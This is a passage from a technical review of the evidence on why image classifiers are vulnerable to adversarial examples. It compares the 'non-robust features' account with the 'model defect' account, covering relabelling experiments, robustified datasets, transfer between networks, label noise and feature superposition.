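The random-target version has a flaw, which Ilyas and colleagues had in mind when they designed the fixed-target version. An attack can shift a robust feature slightly, even though it cannot reverse it. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack can move it by 0.1. After random relabelling, half the pictures labelled "cat" are cats, at 1.1, and half are dogs, at −0.9, for an average of 0.1. The pictures labelled "dog" average −0.1. The robust feature now weakly predicts the new label, and a network could learn to classify ordinary cats and dogs from it.

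Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect. Goh took the ten features of a robust linear classifier, whose robustness can be proved, and trained a linear classifier on the relabelled sets using only those features. After training on the random-target version, it scored 23.5% on the ordinary test set. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that score is for the nine-class ImageNet. Ilyas and colleagues reported 63.3% on CIFAR-10, the dataset Goh used. Leaked robust features therefore explain at least 13.5 of the 53.3 points above the 10% expected from guessing, or about a quarter. More complex robust features could explain more.

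On the fixed-target version, the same classifier scored 6.8%, worse than guessing. This is expected because a dog labelled "frog" still has the robust features of a dog, so a classifier that uses them learns the wrong label. Goh concluded that most of the accuracy in this version plausibly does come from non-robust features.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, suggested that the new network may instead be learning to copy the first, a process known as distillation. The labels in the relabelled set are, after all, the first network's answers. Wallace showed that a network can learn to classify ordinary pictures from a training set of unaltered pictures whose labels are all wrong. On this view, learning from adversarial examples is one case of learning from a network's errors.

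Engstrom and colleagues replied with an example. A moderately accurate network may have learned to associate green backgrounds with frogs, and so label a horse on grass "frog". A second network trained on such mistakes learns the same association, which helps it recognise real frogs. The second network has copied a feature that is useful only because it predicts the label in ordinary pictures. They argued that the relabelled sets work the same way, and that copied features are what they had claimed to find. Networks with different architectures learn from the same set, so copying the first network's weights cannot be the explanation.

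They also rejected a comparison with linear classifiers. A linear classifier with d weights can be recovered from its outputs on d + 1 points of almost any kind, so learning from its errors is unsurprising. A deep network can fit far more labellings than a linear classifier can, and its outputs on a training set do not determine it. They cited a failed attempt by Milli and colleagues to reconstruct an 18-layer network from its outputs on random noise.

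The reply is right that copied features must be useful. But Wallace's experiment shows that learning from wrong labels is not by itself evidence of features people can't see, since green backgrounds are visible. The argument again depends on the fixed-target version, where the visible features point to the wrong class.

### A training set meant to contain only robust features

The second set was meant to do the opposite: keep the robust features and make all others useless. If non-robust features in the data cause the vulnerability, standard training on such a "robustified" set should produce a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues built it in four steps:

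1. Train a network adversarially, with an l2 budget of 0.5.
2. For each training picture, record the outputs of this network's last layer but one. The network computes its final scores as weighted sums of these numbers, so they are the features it uses.
3. Take another training picture at random and change it, over 1,000 small steps, until it produces nearly the same numbers.
4. Give the result the first picture's label.

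Because the starting picture is chosen at random, any feature that the robust network ignores should keep roughly its starting value, which is unrelated to the label. A second set, built in the same way from a standard network, serves as a control. The table gives results on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, l2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, l2 budget 0.5 |
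|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ordinary data | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Standard, control set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Standard, robustified set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial, ordinary data | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Changing only the training data raised robust accuracy from 4.5% to 48.2% at the smaller budget. Neither PGD with up to 2,500 steps nor an attack with a different loss lowered that figure by more than two points. The same network reached 62.5% robust accuracy on new robustified images, so part of the remaining gap to adversarial training comes from the difference between robustified and ordinary images.

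Ilyas and colleagues concluded that vulnerability is partly a property of the dataset and not of standard training as such. Engstrom and colleagues presented the result as a counterexample to the claim that a certain architecture or optimiser makes networks vulnerable whatever the data, because networks with the usual architectures and training methods became more robust when trained on this dataset. This is not emergence in the sense used here, since the researchers used an adversarially trained network to construct the dataset.

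Later tests suggested that this robustness was fragile. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the robustified set and tested the resulting network at an l2 budget of 0.5. Its robust accuracy was 15.7% under 1,000 steps of PGD and 3.7% under AutoAttack. With a set built from a network trained against l-infinity attacks, robust accuracy at 4/255 was 17.6% under PGD and 3.5% under AutoAttack. For an adversarially trained network, accuracy under AutoAttack is usually only a few points lower than under PGD, so Li and colleagues suspect that training on the robustified set obscures the gradient. These tests used larger budgets than 0.25, where Ilyas and colleagues had found most of the robustness.

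Li and colleagues also questioned whether robust features exist in real data, or at least whether anyone can extract them. The first doubt goes too far, because adversarially trained networks keep much of their accuracy under AutoAttack and must therefore be computing something from ordinary images that survives the attack. Only the attempt to transfer this to another network through a training set failed.

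*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* includes a 2026 replication that shows where the robustness gives out. It used l-infinity budgets and PGD:

| Training (CIFAR-10) | 3/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, ordinary data | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Standard, robustified set | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Adversarial, ordinary data | 83.2% | 61.6% |

This does not contradict the original figures, because the budgets differ. Ilyas and colleagues tested perturbations up to 0.5 in l2 norm, and changing every pixel value by 3/255 already amounts to about 0.65. The original effect appears at the small budget and has almost disappeared at 5/255, where robust accuracy was 9.3%. On photographed house numbers, training on the robustified set gave 12.7% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 63.2% for adversarial training.

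The collapse might have happened because the new network uses robust features but has other defects that an attacker can exploit, or because it went back to non-robust features. The replication favours the second explanation. Most of the successful attacks at 8/255 also changed the answers of separately trained copies of the network, which suggests that the attacks altered something the copies had all learned from the data. The researchers also used the new network to build another robustified set. The pictures in that set looked like their random starting points, as pictures built from a standard network do, rather than like the pictures whose labels they carried.

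The data alone do not determine whether a network becomes robust. At 3/255, robust accuracy rose elevenfold with no change to the training method, which shows that the data matter. But at 8/255, a training set built from a robust network's own features gave almost no robustness, while adversarial training on ordinary images gave 61.6% robust accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues had already said in 2019 that they did not hold the dataset solely responsible. As the replication explains, the features a network uses depend on how it processes its input as well as on the dataset.

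This result weakens the evidence that non-robust features in the data are the main cause of adversarial vulnerability, since networks remained vulnerable at the usual perturbation budget after an attempt to remove those features. It also gives no reason to expect standard training to become robust, because standard training still learned fragile features from data filtered through a robust network.

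Others have tried to build better sets of this kind. *A Survey on Dataset Distillation* (2023) describes two attempts. Tsilivis and colleagues use adversarial training when constructing a small synthetic training set, while Wu and colleagues choose the training images to minimise the error under attack of a network trained on them. The 2026 replication calls attempts to close the gap largely unsuccessful.

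### Fragile parts of robust patterns

The robustified set would work as intended only if robust and non-robust features were separate. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* tests its hypothesis that they are entangled. A non-robust network might respond to the texture of a dog's nose, while a robust network responds to the whole dog. The texture predicts "dog" because it appears with the rest of the dog, but an attacker can fake it with a much smaller change than faking the whole dog would take.

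The researchers combined the two constructions by training networks on relabelled adversarial examples, where only non-robust features were useful, and testing them on robustified test pictures, where only robust features should be useful. If the two kinds of feature were separate, a network trained with random targets should do no better than guessing. One trained with fixed targets should do worse than guessing, since any robust features it had learned would point to the wrong class.

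Both networks did better than guessing, by a small margin on CIFAR-10 and a clear one on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 images robustified with a network trained at an l2 budget of 0.5, the random-target network scored 23.4% and the fixed-target network 14.3%, compared with 10% for guessing. On a nine-class ImageNet, they scored 28.6% and 24.4%, compared with 11.1% for guessing.

Another possible interpretation of these numbers is that robustified pictures may still contain non-robust features, as the replication found for the training set, and a network that uses only non-robust features could rely on those. The experiment does not distinguish between the two interpretations. On either one, nobody has yet produced pictures that contain only robust features.

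The hypothesis makes non-robust features less mysterious. A network that had learned to recognise the whole dog would need the nose less, but the standard loss does not reward a network for replacing the nose with the whole dog. The hypothesis therefore supports optimism less than it might seem to.

### Do different networks learn the same fragile features?

According to the feature account, attacks transfer between networks because networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues therefore predicted that attacks made for a ResNet-50 would transfer best to the architectures that are best at learning the features it uses.

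Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target set, which contains the ResNet-50's non-robust features, and measured each one's accuracy on ordinary test images. They also trained the same architectures on ordinary data and measured how often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled them. The architectures that learned most from the fixed-target set were also fooled most often. The pattern held when an attack counted as successful only if it produced the attacker's chosen label. Engstrom and colleagues pointed out that Nakkiran's adversarial examples fit the same pattern, since they do not transfer and new networks learn nothing useful from them.

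Five architectures is a small sample, and an architecture that resembles a ResNet-50 might do well on both measures for other reasons, such as having similar defects. Still, the results matched a risky prediction of the feature account.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* reports that a standard network scored only 58.3% on test pictures built from the features of another standard network, but 79.9% on pictures built from those of a slightly robust network, trained at an l2 budget of 1/16. Standard networks therefore seem to share their more robust features more than their fragile ones. Likewise, attacks aimed at a particular wrong label hardly ever transferred when made on a standard network, but transferred far better when made on a slightly robust one. One explanation is that an object has many equally useful fragile features, and each network learns a different selection of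 them.

Li and colleagues asked whether fragile features are also shared between networks that learn in different ways. They compared supervised learning with three methods that learn from pictures without labels:

- contrastive learning, in which a network learns to recognise two altered copies of a picture as the same picture;
- masked image modelling, in which it fills in hidden parts of a picture;
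- diffusion, in which it learns to remove added noise.

They trained networks by each method on a robustified set and on a non-robust set of the kind Ilyas and colleagues used as a control. Both sets came from supervised networks. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's features, using the labels of the same set, and tested it on ordinary pictures. To make the methods comparable, they divided each score by the score of the same method trained on ordinary data. A value of 1 would mean that the method scored as well as it did when trained on ordinary data.

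| Learning method (CIFAR-10) | Robustified set | Non-robust set |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Masked image modelling | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| Diffusion | 0.83 | 0.51 |

The robustified pictures were useful to every method, while the non-robust ones were useful mainly to supervised learning. The contrast was sharper on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, where the non-robust set scored 0.65 under supervised learning and between 0.07 and 0.14 under the other methods. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning rather than "real" features of the pictures.

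That conclusion depends on what "real" means. In the non-robust set, each picture looks like its random starting point, and only a faint pattern connects it to its label. A method that learns without labels is more likely to represent the objects that fill the picture than this pattern, so it would do badly here even if the pattern predicted the label perfectly. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature useful if it agrees with the label, and these results do not show that the patterns fail to meet that definition.

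The results do bear on the premise that training finds non-robust features, because they show that the objective affects which ones it finds. But leaving labels out of the main part of training did not produce robustness. Li and colleagues trained networks on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures by each method and attacked them with AutoAttack at 4/255. Robust accuracy was 0.2% for contrastive learning, 2.3% for masked image modelling and 3.4% for diffusion, compared with zero for supervised learning. The three networks trained without labels still had a final layer trained on labels in the standard way, which may have contributed to their low robustness.

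Attacks also transferred poorly between networks trained with different learning methods, even when the networks had the same architecture, but transferred well between three different architectures trained with labels. Two networks therefore have to learn in a similar way, not just from similar data, to share weaknesses.

### What non-robust features do when nobody is attacking

If non-robust features raise accuracy on unaltered images, a network that ignores them loses some accuracy. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* estimates this loss using five medical image datasets, which include tissue slides, chest X-rays and ultrasound scans. For each dataset, the researchers trained three networks: one with standard training, one with adversarial training, and one only on relabelled adversarial examples made with an l-infinity budget of 4/255. They averaged the scores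 over classes so that common conditions would not dominate.

The third network did much better than guessing on all five collections. Its accuracy was 59.2% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. The study used only random targets, the version of the experiment in which Goh found leakage, so robust features may account for part of these scores.

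The other two networks show what is at stake:

| Test pictures | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| Tissue slides, corrupted | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| Retinal scans, corrupted | 27.7% | 60.9% |

The corruptions, such as blur, noise and altered contrast, involved no attacker. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 2 to 12 points across the five collections. It raised accuracy on corrupted pictures by 8 to 33 points in every collection except the chest X-rays. Under AutoAttack, the standard networks were almost never right, while the adversarially trained ones were right between 57% and 74% of the time.

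Some of the accuracy lost on clean images may be due to the difficulty of adversarial training rather than the loss of useful features. Even so, the pattern fits the feature account's prediction. A developer who trains and tests on clean images from one source will find the standard network more accurate, and will discover its weakness only when the images change.

*Natural Jammers* (October 2026) studies cases where non-robust features do harm on unaltered pictures. The researchers ran a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on the 50,000 pictures of the ImageNet validation set. Both networks were right on 66.1% of the pictures and both were wrong on 19.6%. Only the standard network was right on 10.0%, and only the robust network on 4.3%. The researchers call these last 2,140 pictures "jammed" and argue that non-robust features misled the standard network on them. When they compared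 the standard network with 17 different robust networks, the jammed share ranged from 3.1% to 5.3%.

Tests that blurred the pictures to remove fine detail support this view. The standard network had by definition misclassified all the jammed pictures, but it got 31.8% of them right after blurring. On the pictures that only the standard network had classified correctly, stronger blurring cut its accuracy from 100% to 23.7%. Fine detail therefore seems to have misled the network on the jammed pictures and helped it on the others.

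The researchers then moved the fine detail of jammed pictures onto other pictures, which both networks had classified correctly. The standard network gave the jammed picture's wrong label to only 0.17% of the combined pictures. The researchers infer that fine detail misleads the network only when combined with the coarse structure of its own picture. This was a hard test, however, because the new pictures contained enough evidence for both networks to classify them correctly.

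Cropping 2% from the edges removed 738 pictures from the jammed group and added 873 new ones, so the group stayed roughly the same size. Which pictures were jammed also depended heavily on the architecture. The researchers take this as a sign that jamming arises from the network and the data together rather than from faults in particular pictures.

A simpler explanation could account for part of these findings. Any two imperfect classifiers disagree on some pictures, and many of those will be borderline cases where a small crop or a little blur can change the prediction. Also, because the group was chosen to include only pictures the standard network got wrong, the network's accuracy on it can only rise when the pictures change. Comparing two standard networks in the same way would show how much of the 4.3% is ordinary disagreement.

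If the researchers are right, non-robust features cause errors that the standard loss penalises, since every jammed picture is misclassified without having been altered. But the counts suggest that better standard training would not remove all of these features. The standard network correctly classified 5,002 pictures that the robust one got wrong, and misclassified 2,140 that the robust one got right, so it came out 5.7 percentage points ahead. Minimising the average loss discourages features that mislead more often than they help, but not the rest, and an attacker can use those too.

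## The view that adversarial examples are defects in the model

According to the defect account, a classifier fails under attack because training left it with errors that the data did not require. It may have memorised mislabelled pictures, interpolated badly between training examples, or stored so many features in so few dimensions that they interfere. This view can support optimism, because developers already work on such faults for other reasons. They collect more data, correct labels and use regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training set too closely. If adversarial examples come only from faults like these, they should disappear as the methods improve, even if nobody trains networks against attacks.

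### Attacks that work on one network only

An attack should fool other networks if it uses a feature of the data that they have also learned, but not if it exploits a flaw specific to one network. Nakkiran set out to build attacks that exploit only such flaws.

PGD is a poor tool for this, because a step towards the attacker's class tends to add real evidence of that class. To turn a dog into a plane, for example, PGD may make the picture bluer, since planes usually appear against the sky. Nakkiran therefore trained one ResNet18, an 18-layer network, as the target, and ten more from different random starting weights. Each step of the attack lowers the sum

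L(f, x, y_target) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

Here f is the target network, the fᵢ are the ten others, y is the correct label and y_target is the label the attacker wants. The first term pushes f towards the attacker's label, and the second pushes the other networks towards the correct one. A change that would fool all eleven networks raises the second term, so the attack is left with changes that fool f alone.

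Nakkiran then tried the altered CIFAR-10 pictures on a newly trained ResNet18 that had played no part in the attack:

| Attack | Fools the target network | Fools a new network |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, l-infinity budget 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's attack, same budget | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| PGD, l2 budget 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Nakkiran's attack, same budget | 99.3% | 1.7% |

Nakkiran also repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed targets. A network trained on l-infinity PGD pictures scored 23.7% on ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures. A network trained on pictures from the new attack scored 2.5%, well below the 10% expected from guessing, but it scored 75.9% when every test label was shifted by one. It had learned to recognise the visible objects and shift their labels, and had learned nothing useful from the alterations.

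Ordinary networks therefore have flaws, within the usual perturbation budget, that match no pattern other networks can use. The importance of these flaws is less clear, because Nakkiran had to add a term to the loss to isolate them, and plain PGD attacks often transferred. But the PGD results are also awkward for the feature account. The network trained on l-infinity PGD images scored 40.4% on the shifted labels, so it relied more on the visible objects than on the faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues had found the opposite with their l2 attack.

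### Flaws that come from fitting the training set

Mislabelled training data can produce this kind of fragility. Nakkiran showed this with a task that has no non-robust features by any reasonable definition. Each image is the size of a CIFAR-10 image and is either all white (every pixel value is +1) or all black (every pixel value is −1). Nakkiran added random noise of up to 0.1 to each value and gave 10% of the images the wrong label.

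A robust classifier for this task only has to check whether the pixel values are above or below zero. The values in a white picture lie between 0.9 and 1.1, so a change of less than 0.9 cannot take any of them below zero. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. A change of 0.01, about a ninetieth of what the simple classifier can withstand, was then enough to flip the network's answer on almost every test picture.

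When Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the training set, the network was robust. Early in training, the network learns to separate black from white. Later it also fits the wrong labels, which requires its output to change sharply between nearby inputs.

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved a result about data that fall into small clusters, each with one correct label. If the training set includes a mislabelled example in every cluster, any classifier that fits all the training labels is vulnerable to adversarial examples throughout those clusters.

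The squares form two clusters. Any two white pictures differ by at most 0.2 in each number, so an attacker with a budget of 0.2 can turn any white test picture into a white training picture that the classifier has learned to call black. By the theorem's formula, about 106 training pictures are enough to make this 99% certain. Nakkiran's network failed at a budget one-twentieth of that size, so it must have been wrong about much more than the mislabelled pictures.

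Sanyal and colleagues saw the same process in a task built from two handwritten digits plus noise. The adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training pictures of the opposite class. These adversarial examples were far rarer early in training, before the network had fitted the wrong labels.

They also found wrong labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10, and noticed that adversarially trained networks do not fit them. When they gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST training images, a standard network fitted the whole set. An adversarially trained network got 997 training images wrong, 994 of which had random labels.

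This suggests another reason why adversarial training lowers standard accuracy. A network that does not memorise isolated examples will also fail to learn rare pictures with correct labels, such as an unusual kind of cat, and will then misclassify similar test pictures. In their CIFAR-10 comparison, training against l2 perturbations of up to 1.0 lowered accuracy from 99.98% to 86.03% on the training set and from 95.25% to 81.62% on the test set. On the feature account, this drop comes from losing useful non-robust features, but some of it may come from rare examples the network failed to learn.

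However, correcting the labels does not make a network robust. Sanyal and colleagues also blame standard training for producing decision boundaries that are too simple and pass closer to the data than necessary. More detailed labels helped. They trained one network on the fine classes of CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, and added up its scores within broader groups. At every attack budget they tried, it made fewer errors than a network trained directly on the broad groups. It became more robust without adversarial training, as the defect account would predict.

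More data may not fix every defect of this kind. *Classification and Adversarial examples in an Overparameterized Linear Model* (2021) studies a linear classifier that fits every training point exactly. Even with low-dimensional inputs and correct labels, the classifier is vulnerable to adversarial examples because it fits the target function poorly, and it remains vulnerable as the number of samples goes to infinity.

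Replying to Nakkiran, Ilyas and colleagues welcomed the squares as a neat demonstration that overfitting can cause adversarial examples. They maintained that removing such defects would not stop attacks that use non-robust features. How much that matters in practice depends on what share of attacks use those features.

### How often ordinary attacks exploit private flaws

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* estimates this share. The researchers attacked one network with PGD and gave the altered pictures to four others, identical except for their random starting weights. For each picture, they measured how far the four networks' average prediction moved, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares two sets of probabilities. They then divided that distance by the average distance between predictions for ordinary pictures of the two classes involved.

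A score of 1 means the attack moved the other networks' prediction as far as replacing the picture with a real one of the attacker's class would. A score near 0 means the prediction hardly moved, so the attack exploited something peculiar to the attacked network. The researchers call such cases adversarial bugs. The last column of the table gives the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.1.

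| Training (CIFAR-10) | Budget | Robust accuracy | Attacks scoring below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| Standard | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| Standard | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Sharpness-aware | 1/255 | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| Sharpness-aware | 3/255 | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| Sharpness-aware | 8/255 | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |

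Most of the smallest successful attacks on the standard network exploited flaws that the other networks did not share. Plain PGD can therefore find such flaws without Nakkiran's extra term, as long as the budget is small. At larger budgets, nearly all the attacks also affected the other networks.

These figures give a rough estimate of how much vulnerability would remain without the private flaws. The standard network got 94.1% of unaltered pictures right. If every attack that scored below 0.1 had failed, its robust accuracy at 3/255 would have been about 40% instead of 3.7%. At 8/255 it would still have been below 1%. The 40% is a high estimate, because PGD might have found another way to fool the network on the same pictures.

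Private flaws are also unstable. The researchers took pictures altered with a budget of 16/255 and applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training. Ordinary PGD pictures kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. Pictures made by Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to the correct label. The loss also changes sharply around these pictures, as if each attack had found a small region where the network is wrong.

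This suggested sharpness-aware minimisation as a remedy. At each update, this training method looks for the small change to the weights that would raise the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at that point. It never alters the pictures, so it is much closer to standard training than to adversarial training. An earlier study found that it gives some robustness to small attacks without lowering standard accuracy, and suggested that it leads networks to learn more robust features.

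The results in the table support the first finding but not the explanation. At 1/255, sharpness-aware training raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1% and cut the share of attacks on private flaws by more than half. To estimate how large a change has to be to alter the features a network uses, the researchers searched for the smallest change that fooled the network, using only the gradients of other networks trained in the same way, which do not share its private flaws. This change averaged 0.013 under l-infinity for both standard and sharpness-aware training, compared with 0.051 for adversarial training. Sharpness-aware training had removed many private flaws but left the features as fragile as before, and it gave no protection at 8/255, where private flaws hardly matter.

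This is the most direct test of the optimistic forecast so far, because the researchers reduced a known defect and then measured the model's vulnerability. At the usual budget, almost all of it remained.

The measure rests on the assumption that a weakness shared by several networks reflects a feature of the data. But networks trained on the same data might also share a defect. If they do, some of the attacks that this study attributes to features are actually due to defects.

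### Interference between features that share dimensions

A layer of a network turns its input into a list of activations, one for each neuron. Researchers often treat a feature as a direction in the space of those activations. A layer with 20 neurons has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold many more features if their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Each feature then produces a faint false signal in the others. These signals do little harm on ordinary inputs, because only a few features are present at once and the network can learn a threshold that blocks faint signals.

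An attacker can make the false signals add up. Suppose that 100 features share 20 dimensions evenly, so a typical pair overlaps by 0.2, and that the attacker may change the input by a total length of 1. If every feature had its own dimension, the attacker could raise the network's reading of a chosen feature by at most 1, by changing only that feature. Under superposition, the attacker does better by changing the chosen feature by 0.45 and each of the other 99 by about 0.09, up or down depending on the sign of its overlap. The chosen feature contributes 0.45 and the others contribute 99 × 0.09 × 0.2, or about 1.8, so the reading rises by about 2.2. When features are spread evenly, the gain is the square root of the number of features per dimension, which here is √5.

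*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed this link between superposition and adversarial examples. It describes small networks trained to compress a list of features into a narrower layer and then reproduce the list. The networks pack in more features when each one appears more rarely. As superposition formed, vulnerability to attack more than tripled, closely following the number of features per dimension.

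Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions, using networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions. They varied how often features appeared across 30 networks and found that those with more superposition were generally more vulnerable. They then trained similar networks adversarially, which reduced superposition. The average overlap between features was about twice as large in the non-robust networks as in the robust ones.

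But the amount of superposition only partly explained how vulnerable the networks were. Vulnerability dipped when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs, and adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition predicted. Gorton and Lewis suggest that some arrangements of overlapping features are more robust than others.

The arrangement is the subject of Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They built a task in which each input contains evidence for several classes and the label is the class with the most evidence. The network has to pass this evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. If W is the matrix that maps the input to this layer, and w_a and w_b are the directions from which the network reads the scores of classes a and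 b, the best l2 attack for turning a into b is proportional to

Wᵀ(w_b − w_a)

Under this formula, the attacker changes the evidence for every class whose direction overlaps with w_b − w_a, including classes unrelated to a or b. PGD produced nearly the same attacks without using the formula. The cosine similarity between its changes and the predicted ones was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random changes score about 0. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network represented each class with its own direction, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

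Stevinson and colleagues could also explain why attacks transfer. Networks tend to keep features apart if they often occur together, so correlations in the data restrict how a network can arrange its features. With uncorrelated inputs, networks trained from different random starts learned different arrangements, and 5% of attacks transferred between them. When the inputs were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. Correlations across all the classes forced almost identical arrangements, and transfer rose to 98%.

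This weakens the argument that transfer between networks suggests they have learned the same non-robust features. Here the transfer came from the same interference, which disappears when the layer is wide enough. The ensemble measure in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* would classify such attacks as using features of the data. The two accounts are also harder to separate than they seem, because correlations in the data determine which features interfere.

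Superposition explains the relabelling experiments less well. Gorton and Lewis suggest that networks learn from relabelled adversarial examples because the alterations contain interfering combinations of useful signals, but they did not test this.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* connects the two accounts in another way. It uses the same kind of toy network, with 30 features built to be robust (values up to 6) and 70 built to be non-robust (values up to 0.2). At all four sparsity levels tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features. The standard network kept all 100 features at two of those levels. The paper proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by discarding non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to represent.

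The match is exact, but the design of the data made it likely. The attacker's budget was a tenth of the average length of the input, or about 1 or more with these values. This is at least five times the largest value a non-robust feature can take, so the attack could overwhelm any of them. The network also has to reproduce its input rather than predict a label, so "non-robust" here means faint and easily overwritten, whereas Ilyas and colleagues meant a feature that predicts the label and reverses under attack. The experiment shows that both accounts can describe the same network, but not that they do so for image classifiers.

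### Does superposition explain attacks on real networks?

Nobody has a way to adjust superposition directly in a large network, so the evidence there is indirect. Gorton and Lewis compared ResNet18 models adversarially trained on ImageNet at different l2 budgets. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few directions in a long learned list. Rebuilding should be harder when more features are superposed. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust models more accurately, which fits the theory. In the last stage of the network, pictures altered by PGD attacks also activated 2.8 times as many of the listed features as unaltered pictures did.

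An autoencoder's error is only a stand-in for superposition, however, and a different stand-in gives a different answer. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also used sparse autoencoders, but counted the features a layer effectively uses. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of total activation that go to each feature, the count is

F = exp( − p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − … )

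Four features with equal shares count as four. If one of them takes 97% and the others 1% each, they count as about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition.

Bereska and colleagues found that the effect of adversarial training on superposition depended on the task and the size of the network. If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should always reduce superposition. Adversarially trained networks used up to twice as many features as standard ones when there were two classes to tell apart, but up to 60% fewer when there were ten. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost features while the deeper layers gained many.

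This contradicts the simple claim that robust networks have less superposition, but not the claim that interference can be attacked. The count F does not measure how the features overlap, and in a network with more features, they could still overlap in ways that are harder to attack.

One objection to the toy-model evidence is that a network that has learned more features gives an attacker more to exploit, so superposition and vulnerability might rise together without one causing the other. This was a fair criticism of the original correlation, but the later experiments resolved it for toy networks, because attacks stopped working once every class had its own dimension, regardless of the number of classes.

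Another objection concerns the measure of features per dimension, which is the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of dimensions. Doubling a layer's weights quadruples this measure, but in many classifiers it would not change any predicted label. The toy networks, however, use the same weights to compress the features and to restore them, and the loss compares the result with the original values, so doubling the weights would ruin the output. The measure is therefore meaningful in the toy models, but it cannot simply be carried over to other networks.

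The objection from network shape is harder to settle. If superposition causes vulnerability, and narrow layers force more of it, then deep, narrow networks should be less robust than shallow, wide ones of the same size and accuracy. Huang and colleagues found the opposite in 2022. Defenders of the superposition explanation reply that two networks with the same number of neurons and the same features should have about the same amount of superposition, whatever their shape. But if each layer has to carry the same information about a picture, a narrow layer must pack it more tightly. The result is therefore evidence against any theory in which vulnerability depends only on how tightly a layer is packed, but weaker evidence against one in which the arrangement of features matters, as the toy experiments suggest it does.

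Stevinson and colleagues provide the closest test on real classifiers. They trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer just before the final scores. They checked whether the overlaps between class directions in that layer predicted how an attack would change the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten.

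*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that robust accuracy in these networks stayed low and roughly flat as the layer widened. Reducing interference in the last layer therefore changed the form of the attacks without making the networks robust. Features could still interfere in earlier layers, where this method does not measure interference, or the attacks could be exploiting something else.

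Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial vulnerability but not necessary for it. The survey similarly concludes that the mechanism is real in controlled examples, but that nobody yet knows how much of the vulnerability of ordinary deep networks it explains.

### A defect that lowers the loss

Wrong labels and sharp pockets in the loss are accidents of training, and a developer can remove them without making the network worse at its task. But superposition lets a network represent more features than it has dimensions, which usually improves its predictions at a given width, so training on the standard loss encourages superposition.

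*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) studied how this changes with size. A language model has to represent more than fifty thousand tokens, which are words and pieces of words, in at most a few thousand dimensions. When many directions share m dimensions, the average squared overlap between them is about 1/m. Doubling m, the model's width, therefore halves the squared overlap, but halving the overlap itself requires four times the width. In the paper's toy model, the loss fell in proportion to 1/m, and networks with more superposition had lower loss than others of the same width. Four families of open language models showed strong superposition and fitted the same pattern.

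Liu and colleagues did not study attacks, and they measured only the layer where a language model scores possible next tokens. Their results may still apply to attacks if interference is a major cause of vulnerability. In the example with 100 features, the attacker's advantage depended on the number of features per dimension. Widening a network lowers that number only if the network does not use the extra room to represent more features. Representing more of what is in the data reduces the standard loss, so there is little reason to expect a network to leave that room unused.

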